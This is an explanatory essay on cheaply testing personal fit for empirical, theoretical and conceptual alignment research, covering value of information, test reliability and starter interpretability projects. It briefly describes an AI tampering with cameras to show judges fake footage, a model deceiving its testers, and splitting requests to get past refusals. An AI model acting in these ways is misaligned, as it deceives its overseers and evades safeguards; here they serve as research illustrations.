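# Cheap tests of personal fit before committing to an alignment research direction

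## What personal fit is and what kinds of alignment research there are

TIME magazine defines AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave as their creators intend. Much of the work stems from the fear that a system with aims its creators did not want could become capable enough to carry out plans that leave people with little influence over the world.

People come to alignment research from software engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and building the skills for a research job can take them several years. Some of those jobs consist of running experiments on trained models, others of proving theorems, and others of arguing about what could go wrong. Most newcomers can't tell in advance which they would do well. This uncertainty is why people are interested in cheap tests, which are activities lasting hours to weeks that a person takes on mainly to learn whether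 a longer commitment would go well. How much a test can reveal depends on what the day-to-day work is like.

### Three kinds of research

Alignment research can be divided by how people evaluate it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines conceptual alignment research as work that people can't evaluate by experiment or by formal methods such as proof. *AI safety technical research*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, instead places research on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical and counts conceptual work as theory. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, by Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), also starts with two categories, but further distinguishes mathematical work, which tends to end in a theorem or a new framework, from conceptual work, which is more philosophical and uses mathematics as one tool for telling whether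 a problem has been solved. Carlsmith's division suits someone testing their fit because a beginner can rerun an experiment or ask someone to check a proof, but has neither option for an argument about AI systems that don't exist yet.

**Empirical alignment research** means experiments on trained AI models, and researchers spend most of the week on code. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still help if the user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. She writes a set of split requests and a program that runs the model on them. The first results make no sense, so she finds and fixes the bug, runs everything again and plots the results. The product is a measurement or a technique, usually with a paper and code. With a small model she may know by the evening that her guess was wrong, but a large training run can take weeks.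 Carlsmith points out in the comments under his essay that researchers still have to understand what they are trying to measure well enough to notice when one measurement gets closer to it than another.

Programming is the most important skill for this work. 80,000 Hours also lists breaking a problem into logical parts, testing hypotheses, attention to detail and a willingness to try many solutions. The work takes less mathematics than outsiders expect. Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, says that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind current AI models, and that coding skill is a much more important prerequisite.

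**Theoretical alignment research** produces definitions, theorems and proofs about agents, learning or oversight. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's current programme, which aims to use a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting to see it happen. A toy problem illustrates the approach. Every number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Sampling scores *m* numbers picked at random and divides their total by *m*, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's alternative starts from an estimate of zero, assuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no hint about another's. It then divides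 the same total by 2³⁰, so each checked number changes the estimate only by its own share of the average. The difference matters for AI because a model that means to deceive its testers could behave well on every input they try.

The group works up from toy problems like this to neural networks. It now has a method that takes the weights of a simple network and estimates its average output over random inputs with less compute than sampling would need. Researchers can judge an attempt at this sort of problem fairly quickly by checking whether the estimator beats sampling. Other parts of the programme offer no such check for now. ARC has yet to fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's hidden structure into a better estimate, and it will not be able to test its ideas about what to align a model *to* for years.

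ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, used a less formal routine, which he described in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternated between thinking of a plausible training algorithm and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. For example, an AI might predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan, then pick the plan whose predicted video human judges would like best. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras and shows the judges fake footage they would like. One such story is enough for Christiano to drop the algorithm and look for another. The stories can also fail. One needed a computer to run a detailed physical simulation of a world containing that same computer, which is impossible, but a more modest version of the story brought the original difficulty back.

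Christiano argues that this can go faster than experiment, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Rogers-Smith, on the other hand, warns that theory lacks feedback from reality and so demands unusually good judgement. I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ 

both can be right. A theorist may throw out three bad ideas in an afternoon and still wait years to learn whether the surviving one works on a real system. Christiano himself put the chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and that only empirical work would matter, at around 50%. The abilities in demand are scarce ones: Ngo lists exceptional mathematical skill, a deep grasp of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions, and he thinks success is even more concentrated in a few people here than elsewhere in alignment.

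**Conceptual alignment research** uses argument to clarify problems, threat models (accounts of how AI might come to cause a catastrophe) and proposals. Researchers spend the week reading, drafting, sending the draft to people who are likely to disagree, and rewriting, and they produce an essay or a report. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, treats philosophy as only one part of this research. The work requires care with arguments and the stamina to keep looking for flaws in one's own.

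Conceptual researchers can't predict how soon they will learn that an idea is wrong. A sharp colleague may find the flaw the same day, or everyone may share the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes alignment research as full of "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper is concerned with AI agents doing the research, but a newcomer whose essay wins praise also has trouble knowing what the praise is worth. Ngo goes further and tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it ends in code or theorems, and that they will have to write those themselves. He makes a partial exception for threat modelling, and his own sense of being good at something came from the conceptual question of what the best argument is that advanced AI will be misaligned.

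### Leads and contributors

Within each kind of work, Rogers-Smith distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing good projects and steering them, from research contributors, who add value mainly by carrying projects out quickly. He took most of this part of his guide from a career FAQ by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The roles overlap, since a lead who can't carry out projects will misjudge what is feasible, and a contributor makes small choices of direction every day.

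An empirical contributor needs to be very good at programming, while an empirical lead needs only moderate programming skill but strong research taste, the ability to judge which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing. Theoretical research offers less choice between the two roles because it has few contributor jobs. Rogers-Smith knew of them only at ARC in May 2022, and 80,000 Hours later found a few at AI companies and most at universities, typically as PhD positions. Most leads have a PhD, though the guide counts ten people without one who were clearly worth funding as leads in April 2022.

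This complicates testing, because a project that someone else designed shows whether a person can carry it out but gives very little evidence of whether they could have thought of it.

### What personal fit means

80,000 Hours, in *How to find the right career for you*, defines personal fit as how well a person can expect to do in a job, given that they put in the effort, measured against someone typical of that field. In an older article, *Personal fit*, the organisation gave a stricter version, a ratio:

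personal fit = (your long-term productivity in the job) ÷ (average productivity of the others likely to take it)

Total impact is then the average impact of the job multiplied by your fit. If the top 30% of people in a field produce twice as much as the average, someone who expects to be in that group may do better to choose that field over one where they expect to be average, even if a typical worker has up to twice the impact in the other field.

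Personal fit is relative to other people who do the work, so a programmer who outperformed everyone at university can have an ordinary fit for a team of such programmers. It is also about how good a person would become with effort, which depends on at least three things that are easy to confuse in a test.

Present skill is the easiest sign of fit to see, but also the easiest to overrate, because it mostly reflects past practice. Speed of improvement can matter more. Suppose one person scores 60 on some scale and gains a point a month, while another scores 40 and gains four. The second overtakes the first within seven months. 80,000 Hours advises comparing your rate of improvement with that of people who have similar experience, and thinks it "probably" predicts long-term success better than present level does. This judgement is sensible, but it isn't backed by a study. Ngo similarly advises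 doing something concrete and seeing how quickly you make progress.

Personal fit also depends on willingness to keep doing the work hour by hour. 80,000 Hours gives the example of people who picture a professor in a tweed jacket lecturing to students, and overlook the hours spent alone on grant applications and university administration. A student can push through a dull course for a grade, but doing that for ten or twenty years is much harder, so someone who is brilliant at debugging but hates it is probably a poor fit for empirical research.

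### The ladder of tests

A ladder of tests is a sequence from cheapest to dearest, with a decision to continue or stop after each. 80,000 Hours currently suggests these rungs:

| Rung | What to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read career reviews and research on the topic; question AI chatbots about the daily work | 2–5 hours |
| 2 | Talk to one person who does the job | 2 hours |
| 3 | Ask a friend for an outside perspective | 2 hours |
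| 4 | Speak to three more people in the area and read one or two books | 20 hours |
| 5 | Do a relevant project, volunteer in a related role or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks |
| 6 | Take a work placement, an internship, a trial position or graduate study | 2–24 months |

The first four rungs take 26 to 29 hours in total, less than a working week. A person can learn from them what the job involves and whether anyone is hiring, but almost nothing about how fast they would improve. That shows only once they are doing the work, so the fifth rung matters a lot in alignment research. 80,000 Hours' rule is to stop investigating when your best guess no longer changes, or when you have used up the time you set aside.

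The idea goes back at least to a career guide that 80,000 Hours (2017) published as a book. Its advisers often met people who wanted to try out economics and immediately applied for a master's degree. The book proposed "cheap tests" instead and illustrated the ladder with policy advising, where the project might be volunteering on a political campaign or starting a blog. That ladder had five steps, starting with an hour or two of reading. Later versions added the friend and the chatbots. The book also recommended *Decisive*, by Chip and Dan Heath. 80,000 Hours' *How to make career decisions* lists both *Decisive* and Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* among its sources. The hours suggested for each step are rules of thumb for careers in general, and nobody worked them out for alignment.

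### Four terms for judging a test

**Correlation** measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test, and their later performance, on the same scale, is 2, 3, 4, 1 and 5. The top scorer performs best, but the second-highest scorer performs worst. The correlation is 0.4, which is about what employers achieve with the best methods they use to select staff.

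**Reliability** is how consistently a test gives the same person the same result when they repeat it. If ten people do one weekend project in March and a similar one in April, and rank in nearly the same order both times, reliability is high. If the April order looks unrelated to the March order, the March results were mostly luck. A reliable test can still be useless for picking researchers if it measures something irrelevant, such as body weight.

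**Predictive validity** is the correlation between a test score and later performance. A fellowship might give applicants a coding test in January, ask mentors in December to rate the people it admitted, and correlate the two. Measuring only people who were already selected usually lowers the correlation. Validity also depends on the outcome measured. A test that predicts mentors' ratings fairly well may not predict who will be leading good projects five years later. In the standard theory of testing, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.5 can have a validity of at most about 0.7.

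**AUC** ("area under the curve") suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as getting a research job. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three people who got jobs had scored 9, 7 and 4, and two who didn't had scored 6 and 3. The successful person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on how rare success is. If only two applicants in a hundred get the job, most high scorers will still miss out.

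## When a cheap test is worth its cost

A test can predict performance well and still waste a month, if the person who takes it would make the same choice whatever the result. Decision theorists judge a test by its **value of information**, which is how much better they expect a decision to be with the result than without it. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, give the standard formula in a paper about conserving wildlife. For a test with a handful of possible results, it comes to:

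value of information = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[V(a) | x] − maxₐ E[V(a)]

Here *x* is a result of the test, P(*x*) is its probability, *a* is one of the available choices and E[V(*a*)] is the expected value of that choice. "Max" means the person takes the choice with the highest expected value. The formula averages the expected value of the best choice after each result, weighted by the probability of that result, and subtracts the expected value of the best choice without the test.

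### An invented example

Suppose a software engineer is thinking of leaving her job for theoretical alignment research. The new direction is worth 10 units a year if she fits it and 1 if she doesn't, and her current job is worth 3. Before any test, she puts her chance of fitting at 20%. Switching is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 a year on average, slightly less than staying, so without a test she should stay.

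She considers a four-week trial project that 70% of people who fit would pass, as would 30% of people who don't. Of 100 people in her position, 20 fit, and 14 of those would pass. The other 80 don't fit, and 24 of those would pass. In total, 38 would pass and 62 would fail, so her chance of passing is 38%.

The same head count tells her what to believe afterwards. Of the 38 people who pass, 14 fit, or about 37%. Of the 62 who fail, 6 fit, or about 10%. This is Bayes' rule, which for a pass reads:

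P(fit | pass) = P(pass | fit) × P(fit) ÷ P(pass) = 0.7 × 0.2 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.37

| | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 38% | 62% |
| Chance that she fits | 37% | 10% |
| Value of switching, per year | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Value of staying, per year | 3 | 3 |
| Best choice | Switch | Stay |

With the test she can expect 0.38 × 4.3 + 0.62 × 3 = 3.5 a year. Without it she would expect 3, so the test is worth 0.5 for each year of the later commitment.

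*The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives the rule that data is worth getting only if its expected value exceeds its cost. Any test is worth less over a short horizon. The engineer gave up about 0.23 units by spending four weeks away from her present path, so the project is worth doing if the commitment would last half a year or more. With a six-month test of the same accuracy, she would give up 1.5 units and need a three-year commitment to break even.

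Even if she passes, she probably doesn't fit, since 24 of the 38 people who pass don't. She should switch anyway, because she gains 7 a year over staying if she fits and loses only 2 if she doesn't. People easily mistake "70% of those who fit will pass" for "70% of those who pass will fit". Meehl and Rosen (1955) dealt with this problem in clinical testing in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, and *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* credits them with noticing that their own colleagues made the mistake.

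The test will most likely change nothing, since the engineer has a 62% chance of failing it and staying where she was. Akinlotan and colleagues work through a similar problem in conservation. The managers of a threatened frog species can leave all 100 frogs where they are or move 50 to a new site. Moving them should bring the total to 135 if the site is free of disease and reduce it to 55 if it isn't. The managers think the two equally likely, so without a test they leave the frogs alone. An imperfect disease test raises the expected total by 10.4 frogs, but there is a 39.5% chance that it comes back positive and the managers leave the frogs where they are, as they would have without it. Someone with savings for only one more test may reasonably care about the chance that it changes nothing as well as its average benefit.

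Knowing her fit for certain would be worth 1.4 a year to the engineer (a 20% chance of gaining 7), so no test can be worth more than that. Rough information is sometimes worth a large share of what certainty would be worth. In *Value of Information: Four Examples*, the LessWrong writer Vaniver imagines a bet on a coin with gum stuck to one face, where the gambler has no idea how the gum affects the odds. Seeing one trial flip before deciding is worth $2, and knowing the coin's exact bias is worth $3.

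### When no result would change the choice

The engineer's two paths are worth the same when her chance of fitting is 2 in 9, about 22%, so she should switch only if her chance is higher than that. If she starts at 5% instead of 20%, a pass raises her chance to about 11%, where switching is worth only 2 a year, and a fail lowers it to about 2%. She stays either way, so the test is worth nothing and she loses the four weeks.

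The test is also worthless to her if she starts out too confident. If she starts at 50%, a fail still leaves her at 30%, so she should switch whatever the result. This test is worth something only to a person who starts between about 11% and 40%, and it is worth most to someone at 22%.

After finding a tick, Vaniver looked into a blood test for Lyme disease and learned that doctors advise against testing people who still have no symptoms after 30 days. Healthy people sometimes test positive, so even a positive result might not justify treatment. Waiting to see whether symptoms appeared cost nothing and could change the decision.

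*Value-of-Information*, a short explainer from Stanford, adds that free information can't make anyone worse off, but this holds only for people who read the result correctly. A discouraging test can harm someone who was right to be hopeful. If the engineer starts at 50% and obeys the test, staying put if she fails, she is on average 0.35 a year worse off than if she had switched without taking it.

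In practice she would have to guess most of these numbers. Vaniver thinks the method suits career choices poorly at first, because listing the options can be harder than choosing between them, and recommends it for deciding on further experiments once the background reading is done. Rough guesses are still often enough to identify a useless test. If she would do the same thing after a pass as after a fail, she can skip the test.

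### Several small projects or one large one

Repetition makes a noisy test better. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two British psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts by how much. If one project has reliability *r*, the average score over *n* comparable projects has reliability:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If one project has a reliability of 0.3, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.63. A reliability of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. The other 70% comes from the occasion, such as a lucky choice of topic or a bug that takes a week to fix. Averaging four projects keeps the 30 and cuts the 70 to 17.5, and 30 out of 47.5 is 63%. Because validity can't exceed the square root of reliability, the ceiling on how well the scores could predict anything rises from about 0.55 to 0.79. Further projects add less,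 and it takes ten to reach a reliability of 0.81.

A four-month project takes as long as four one-month projects, but it usually has only one topic and one supervisor. If the topic turns out to be a poor one, the person spends three more months on it than they would have in a one-month project.

Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024) measured something similar in medicine. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* analysed 592 bedside tests from the exam for intensive-care specialists in Australia and New Zealand. In each test, a candidate examines a patient for ten minutes and then answers two examiners' questions for another ten. One test has a reliability of 0.27, two have 0.42 and four have 0.59. It would take 11 tests to exceed a reliability of 0.8, the usual minimum for high-stakes medical exams.

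Pairs of examiners who watched the same case gave scores that correlated at 0.91, though they had discussed the candidate before recording their final marks. About 63% of the variation in scores came from the cases, which differed in difficulty and suited some candidates better than others, and only 25% came from the candidates' general proficiency. If research projects are similar, a newcomer would learn more from doing a second project than from asking another person to grade the first.

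The figure of 0.3 for a research project is an assumption and may be too high. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that correlations between performances on different medical cases rarely exceed 0.1 to 0.3. If the figure for one project were 0.1, the figure for four would be 0.31.

The formula also assumes that each project measures the same ability equally well, and that luck in one project is unrelated to luck in the next. This assumption fails if someone does an experiment, a proof and an essay, because the average then blends abilities that the person wanted to tell apart. It also fails if the same mentor grades all four projects and likes the person's style. Beginners also learn between projects, so a better fourth project may reflect practice. That is useful evidence of how fast they improve, but it means the fourth project doesn't repeat the same measurement.

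Projects can also be too short. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* describes an exam for surgical trainees that achieved a reliability above 0.8 by using 38 stations of about four and a half minutes each. The paper questions how deeply anyone can assess a surgeon in that time. A weekend likewise leaves little time to choose a problem or recover from a dead end, both of which research leads need to do.

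More cases don't always help, either. In *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a study of a Korean exam, differences between cases explained at most about 2% of the variation, and adding more graded items to each case was the better way to raise reliability. If research worked like that exam, one longer project with frequent feedback would test fit as well as several short ones. But research seems more likely to follow the intensive-care pattern, since so much depends on whether the topic was good.

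### Giving up wrongly and committing wrongly

Among the 100 people in the invented example, 6 fit the new direction but fail the test and stay where they are, losing 7 units a year each. Another 24 pass, switch and turn out not to fit, losing 2 units a year each. The two groups' total losses are close, at 42 and 48 units a year, but each person who wrongly stays loses three and a half times as much as each person who wrongly switches. Someone whose present work is worth 8 units a year would instead lose 7 by switching wrongly and only 2 by staying wrongly.

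Wrongly giving up on a direction also tends to last longer than wrongly committing to one. Someone who commits gets new evidence every week and can leave, but someone who gives up stops getting the evidence that could correct the mistake. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed mathematically that the bias remains even when people try a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. Even among learners who update by Bayes' rule, most end up underestimating an option.

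This changes the engineer's calculation. Suppose the new direction would last five years, and she would know for certain after one year whether she fits. If she switches and doesn't fit, she loses 2 units in total, because she goes back after the first year, whereas wrongly giving up the direction loses her 35. She should switch if her chance of fitting is above about 5%. Even if she failed the four-week project, her chance would be 10%, so the result could not change her decision and she should start without it. 80,000 Hours likewise advises investigating much less when a decision is easily reversible.

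But many commitments are hard to reverse. A person may have moved abroad for a PhD, or left an employer who won't take them back. If the engineer lost another 10 units by returning, her break-even point would rise to about 26%, and the test would again be worth taking.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared junior scientists whose applications to the US National Institutes of Health fell just short of funding with others who narrowly got it. Over the next ten years, those who narrowly missed and carried on published work with substantially higher impact. Part of the gap could arise because weaker applicants quit after a rejection, but in the paper's analysis this doesn't seem to explain all of it. The finding is a good reason to record how close a test result was instead of only "pass" or "fail". It doesn't support persisting after failing badly, because all these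 scientists were good enough to come close to a grant. Hoffman and colleagues similarly suggest giving borderline candidates in their exam extra cases before deciding.

The early tests in a series should therefore be easy to pass. Someone who wrongly passes an early test only has to take the next one, whereas someone who wrongly fails it may never come back. Suppose the engineer will switch only if she passes two tests, and luck in one doesn't affect the other. If both tests are like the original, 9.8 of the 20 people who fit get through on average, along with 7.2 of the 80 who don't, and the pair is worth 0.54 a year. Now suppose the first test is easier, so that 90% of people who fit pass it and so do 50% of those who don't. On its own, this test is slightly worse than the original, at 0.46 a year. But when the original test follows it, 12.6 people who fit get through on average, along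 with 12 who don't, and the pair is worth 0.64 a year.

The drawback is that 58 people in every 100 go on to the second test instead of 38. If the second test is the four-week project, the extra testing loses less than 0.05 units per person, once, while the gain is 0.1 units every year. An early test can still be too easy. For example, almost everyone considering alignment would pass a test of whether they find an introduction to the field interesting.

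### Aiming the test at the decision

80,000 Hours suggests ranking the options and then asking what information would most change the ranking, especially what would rule out the top option. The important questions are often mundane, such as whether the person would get the job if they applied, or whether it would pay enough to cover their student loans.

Quick checks of this kind usually belong first. In another invented case, a programmer needs to get a visa and to like research for a job to work out. There is a 30% chance that she can't get the visa, which takes two hours to find out, and a 60% chance that she will dislike the work, which takes a 160-hour project to find out. Checking the visa first saves her 48 hours on average compared with doing both, because she can skip the project if she can't get the visa. Starting with the project saves her only about one hour, even though it is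 twice as likely to rule the job out.

Lynette Bye, a career coach, describes on the Effective Altruism Forum how she tested whether to become a journalist. She had read that journalists must write quickly, so she tried to draft a blog post every day for a week. She couldn't, but blogging differs so much from journalism that she learned little about her fit. She later thought she should have taken the headline of a short published article, written her own version in a day and compared the two. Next she sent pitches to news outlets and heard nothing back. Even established freelancers get replies only about 20% of the time, so silence was almost as likely whether or not she had the talent. She did find out that she enjoyed writing pitches. She then applied for a journalism fellowship whose application included work tests and an outside evaluation.

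Bye looks for tests whose outcome she can't confidently predict. This is a good filter, since a result she already expects is unlikely to change her mind. But the result also has to depend on the thing she is unsure about. A coin toss is unpredictable but would tell her nothing about it, and a stranger's reply to a pitch depended mostly on other things.

She also writes down her question, her prediction and how confident she is before each week's experiment. She once spent a year in psychology research to see whether she wanted to go to graduate school, without deciding what she wanted to learn from it. By the end she knew she didn't want to go, but she had little sense of her own strengths or what to try next.

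## Short projects in empirical machine learning

Empirical research is the easiest of the three kinds of alignment research for newcomers to try, because they can do a small version of the real work in a weekend on a laptop. This is especially true of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, where experiments on small models often finish within minutes and there is plenty of free teaching material.

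Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, published a plan for beginners in September 2025. He designed it to teach research, but people who follow it also find out quickly how well the work suits them.

### From a month of basics to two-week sprints

Nanda advises someone who already knows some Python and machine learning to spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics. In that time the beginner writes a small language model from scratch and learns a few standard techniques well enough to code them. One of these is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact, such as whether a sentence is in French, from the model's internal numbers. Nanda warns against reading papers for months before writing any code, a mistake he often sees in academic types.

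The beginner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. The question needn't be original, and nobody else has to see the result. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends can pick another problem. After each project, the beginner spends at least an hour reviewing what worked and what they would do differently. Nanda tells people to expect confusion, since working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. He thinks junior researchers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis to test when they still need to explore.

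After that, projects run in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint the person decides whether to go on, and Nanda's default is to drop the project unless it looks truly promising. Sprints that go well grow into longer projects.

Someone who spends three days on each throwaway project will finish about six in four weeks. If one project had a reliability of 0.3 as a measure of fit, the average of six would have a reliability of 0.72. Three-day projects are probably less reliable than that, so the true figure is probably lower. If the first project goes badly, that means little, but it is a worse sign if the sixth goes no better.

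As a test of fit, the scheme starts with its most time-consuming step. A recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda replied that one of the best ways to explore is to try some of the basics. Many newcomers to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project when they apply to work with him at MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people new to AI safety with mentors for about three months. He expects them to learn much more from that weekend about whether they want to do interpretability than they would from reading papers and thinking.

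He made an exception for people asking about theories of change, meaning how a kind of research would eventually make AI safer. Trying things out helps less with that question, because someone can enjoy a weekend of interpretability research and be good at it even if the field turns out to be useless for safety.

Nanda's reply is a mentor's opinion, and it is about whether people want to do the work. A weekend project is weaker evidence about ability, because someone who doesn't know the basics may get nowhere in 20 hours for lack of knowledge they would gain in another month. Doing the weekend before the month still makes sense, because a person who hates the work may save 200 hours.

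People who have never programmed can start with a smaller project. 80,000 Hours suggests a Python program that reminds you to take a break every two hours, which a beginner can write in under 20 minutes. Code usually fails the first time, so even this gives a little experience of debugging.

### One starter project, step by step

In one of Nanda's exercises, the beginner makes a language model write more cheerfully without retraining it. She can use GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that runs on an ordinary laptop. GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Each of the model's 12 layers revises the list. A steering vector is another list of 768 numbers, which the researcher adds to the model's list to change its writing in a particular way.

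To build one, the beginner asks a chatbot for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. She runs GPT-2 on all of them, records the numbers at a middle layer and subtracts one average from the other:

steering vector = (average over happy prompts) − (average over sad prompts)

While GPT-2 continues some new prompts, she changes its numbers at that layer:

new numbers = old numbers + *c* × steering vector

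The coefficient *c* sets how strongly she steers the model. Another model then rates how happy each continuation is, and the ratings should go up. The computing and ratings together cost at most a few dollars.

A beginner may spend most of the first day getting the code to run. She has to find where the software stores the model's activations and average them over the right tokens. The first token of a prompt often has abnormally large activations that can distort the average, so Nanda recommends leaving it out. If she doesn't know this, she may get a useless vector and no error message. Debugging shows her whether she can split a failure into parts and check them one by one, and whether she can tolerate doing so for an afternoon. Past practice makes a big difference, so slow progress in a first project is weak evidence of poor fit.

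If the ratings do go up, the vector might represent happiness, or it might represent holidays if the happy prompts were mostly about holidays and the sad ones about funerals. She can check by rebuilding the vector from cheerful and gloomy prompts about the same topics. She can also add a random vector of the same length, to see whether any disturbance of that size raises the ratings. Nanda tells researchers to assume by default that their findings are false. A beginner who thinks of the holiday explanation without help has shown some of the ability that empirical research requires.

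The ratings can also mislead her. Suppose the average is 4 out of 10 without the vector, 6 at a moderate coefficient and 8 at a high one, but at the high coefficient GPT-2 writes "wonderful" forty times in a row, and the rating model scores that as very happy. If she plots the ratings without reading the continuations, she will report that stronger steering works better.

Small gains need a different check, which is to compare them with the standard error. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points across continuations, the difference between two averages of 20 continuations has a standard error of about 0.6 (2 × √(2/20)). A gain of half a point could then easily be luck.

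By the second evening she has a vector that works at moderate strength. She could try the other eleven layers, test whether subtracting the vector makes the writing sadder, or stop. There is no correct answer, but she can ask herself what she learned in the last two hours. Some people give up at the first bug, while others keep working on a project for days after they have stopped learning from it.

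Almost anyone who follows the instructions carefully will get a working steering vector, so success is only weak evidence of fit. Someone testing their fit learns more from a record of what they predicted, which mistakes they caught without help, and how long each took to find.

### Reproductions, courses and hackathons

A person who reproduces a published paper knows what answer to expect, at least if the paper is right. Nanda recommends replicating and extending a paper as a first project, especially for people without a mentor. Since someone else chose the question and designed the experiment, a reproduction mostly tests implementation and debugging. If the paper reports 80% accuracy and the newcomer gets 55%, she has to find out why. Her code may be wrong, or the paper may have left out an important setting, so a failed reproduction is hard to interpret. One small result may take a few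 days and a whole paper can take hundreds of hours, so it is safer to begin with a single result.

Structured courses remove more of the uncertainty. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) runs a free course of four to five weeks in London for people it selects, and publishes its exercises online. Nanda recommends its chapter on building a small language model. Because the exercises come with solutions, people can quickly check their work, and they can see how fast they learn and whether they like coding for days on end. But the course's designers have already decided what to build and in what order. Researchers may spend half their time working out what to do, so someone can be excellent at the exercises and still hate research.

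*Python & Fellowship Tests*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an autumn that its writer, a career changer, spent working through ARENA and applying for half a dozen fellowships and courses. Two fellowships set timed coding tests. The writer prepared for a week but did much worse than expected, being new to Python and prone to mistakes at speed. Other applications asked for essays about research papers. The writer enjoyed practising Python but disliked all but one of the essays, and concluded that pure research probably wasn't a good fit.

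That conclusion may be too quick, because writing about an assigned paper under an application deadline is a small part of empirical research, and the writer could have disliked it and still enjoyed running experiments. The writer decided to stop applying and spend the time on ARENA and open-source projects, expecting projects to indicate fit much better. Applications also take a lot of time if a person needs many to get one acceptance.

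Weekend hackathons give people a deadline and others to work with. Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs free ones on AI safety topics, in which teams have a few days to choose a question, run an experiment and submit a short report for judging. Participants find out whether they can narrow a question to fit a weekend and whether they enjoy working with others. The result depends heavily on the team, so if one member writes all the code, the others learn almost nothing about their own coding from how the team places.

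| Format | Time | Cost to the participant | What it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway project | 1–5 days | Usually a few dollars | Checking results, deciding what to do next |
| Reproducing a paper | Days for one result, up to hundreds of hours for a whole paper | Little for small models, a lot for large ones | Implementation and debugging |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks full-time, or self-paced online | Free, apart from lost earnings | Speed of learning, liking for coding |
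| Apart hackathon | A weekend | Free | Narrowing a question, teamwork, speed |

The number of participants who later got research jobs would not show which format tests fit best. A course that admits only strong programmers could have an impressive record even if it taught them nothing about their fit. To measure how well the course predicts fit, its organisers would need to follow up the people who left the field as well as those who stayed.

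### What a short project leaves out

Research taste is the largest thing a short project leaves mostly untested. Nanda thinks taste comes with experience, and he includes in it the ability to design an experiment that separates two explanations. Choosing to investigate the repeated "wonderful" takes a little taste, so a weekend project tests it slightly. A weekend is less likely to show whether the person can choose a good research problem, because she may have to work on one for months before she knows whether it was worth choosing.

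Nanda tells beginners to set taste aside because of this delay. He ranks research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them and recommends starting with those where feedback is fastest. A beginner can run dozens of experiments in the time it takes to find out whether one research direction was any good. In the meantime, she can rely on other people's taste by getting a problem from a mentor or modestly extending a published paper. Nanda also warns that novices often become confident in a direction well before they can recognise a bad one, so a beginner's certainty that her own idea is brilliant is poor evidence of taste.

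This is a serious gap for someone who hopes to become a research lead. A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback a little. Nanda suggests repeating a mentor's reasoning back in your own words and asking what you got wrong. This gives feedback in minutes, though it shows how well you understand the mentor's judgement rather than how the research would turn out.

Short projects also leave out work on large shared codebases. Nanda thinks the skills his scheme teaches are often enough for academic labs, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills, because their researchers share code with hundreds of other people. Those engineering skills take far longer to learn. A weekend project also tends to end before the write-up, when people often notice an experiment they forgot to run.

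### When an AI agent writes the code

An AI agent can now build the whole steering experiment from a short request, so a working result is much weaker evidence of the person's own skill than it was a few years ago. Agents can also do much of the research around the code. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the task of fixing, one at a time, ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving up a true answer because the user believes something else). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

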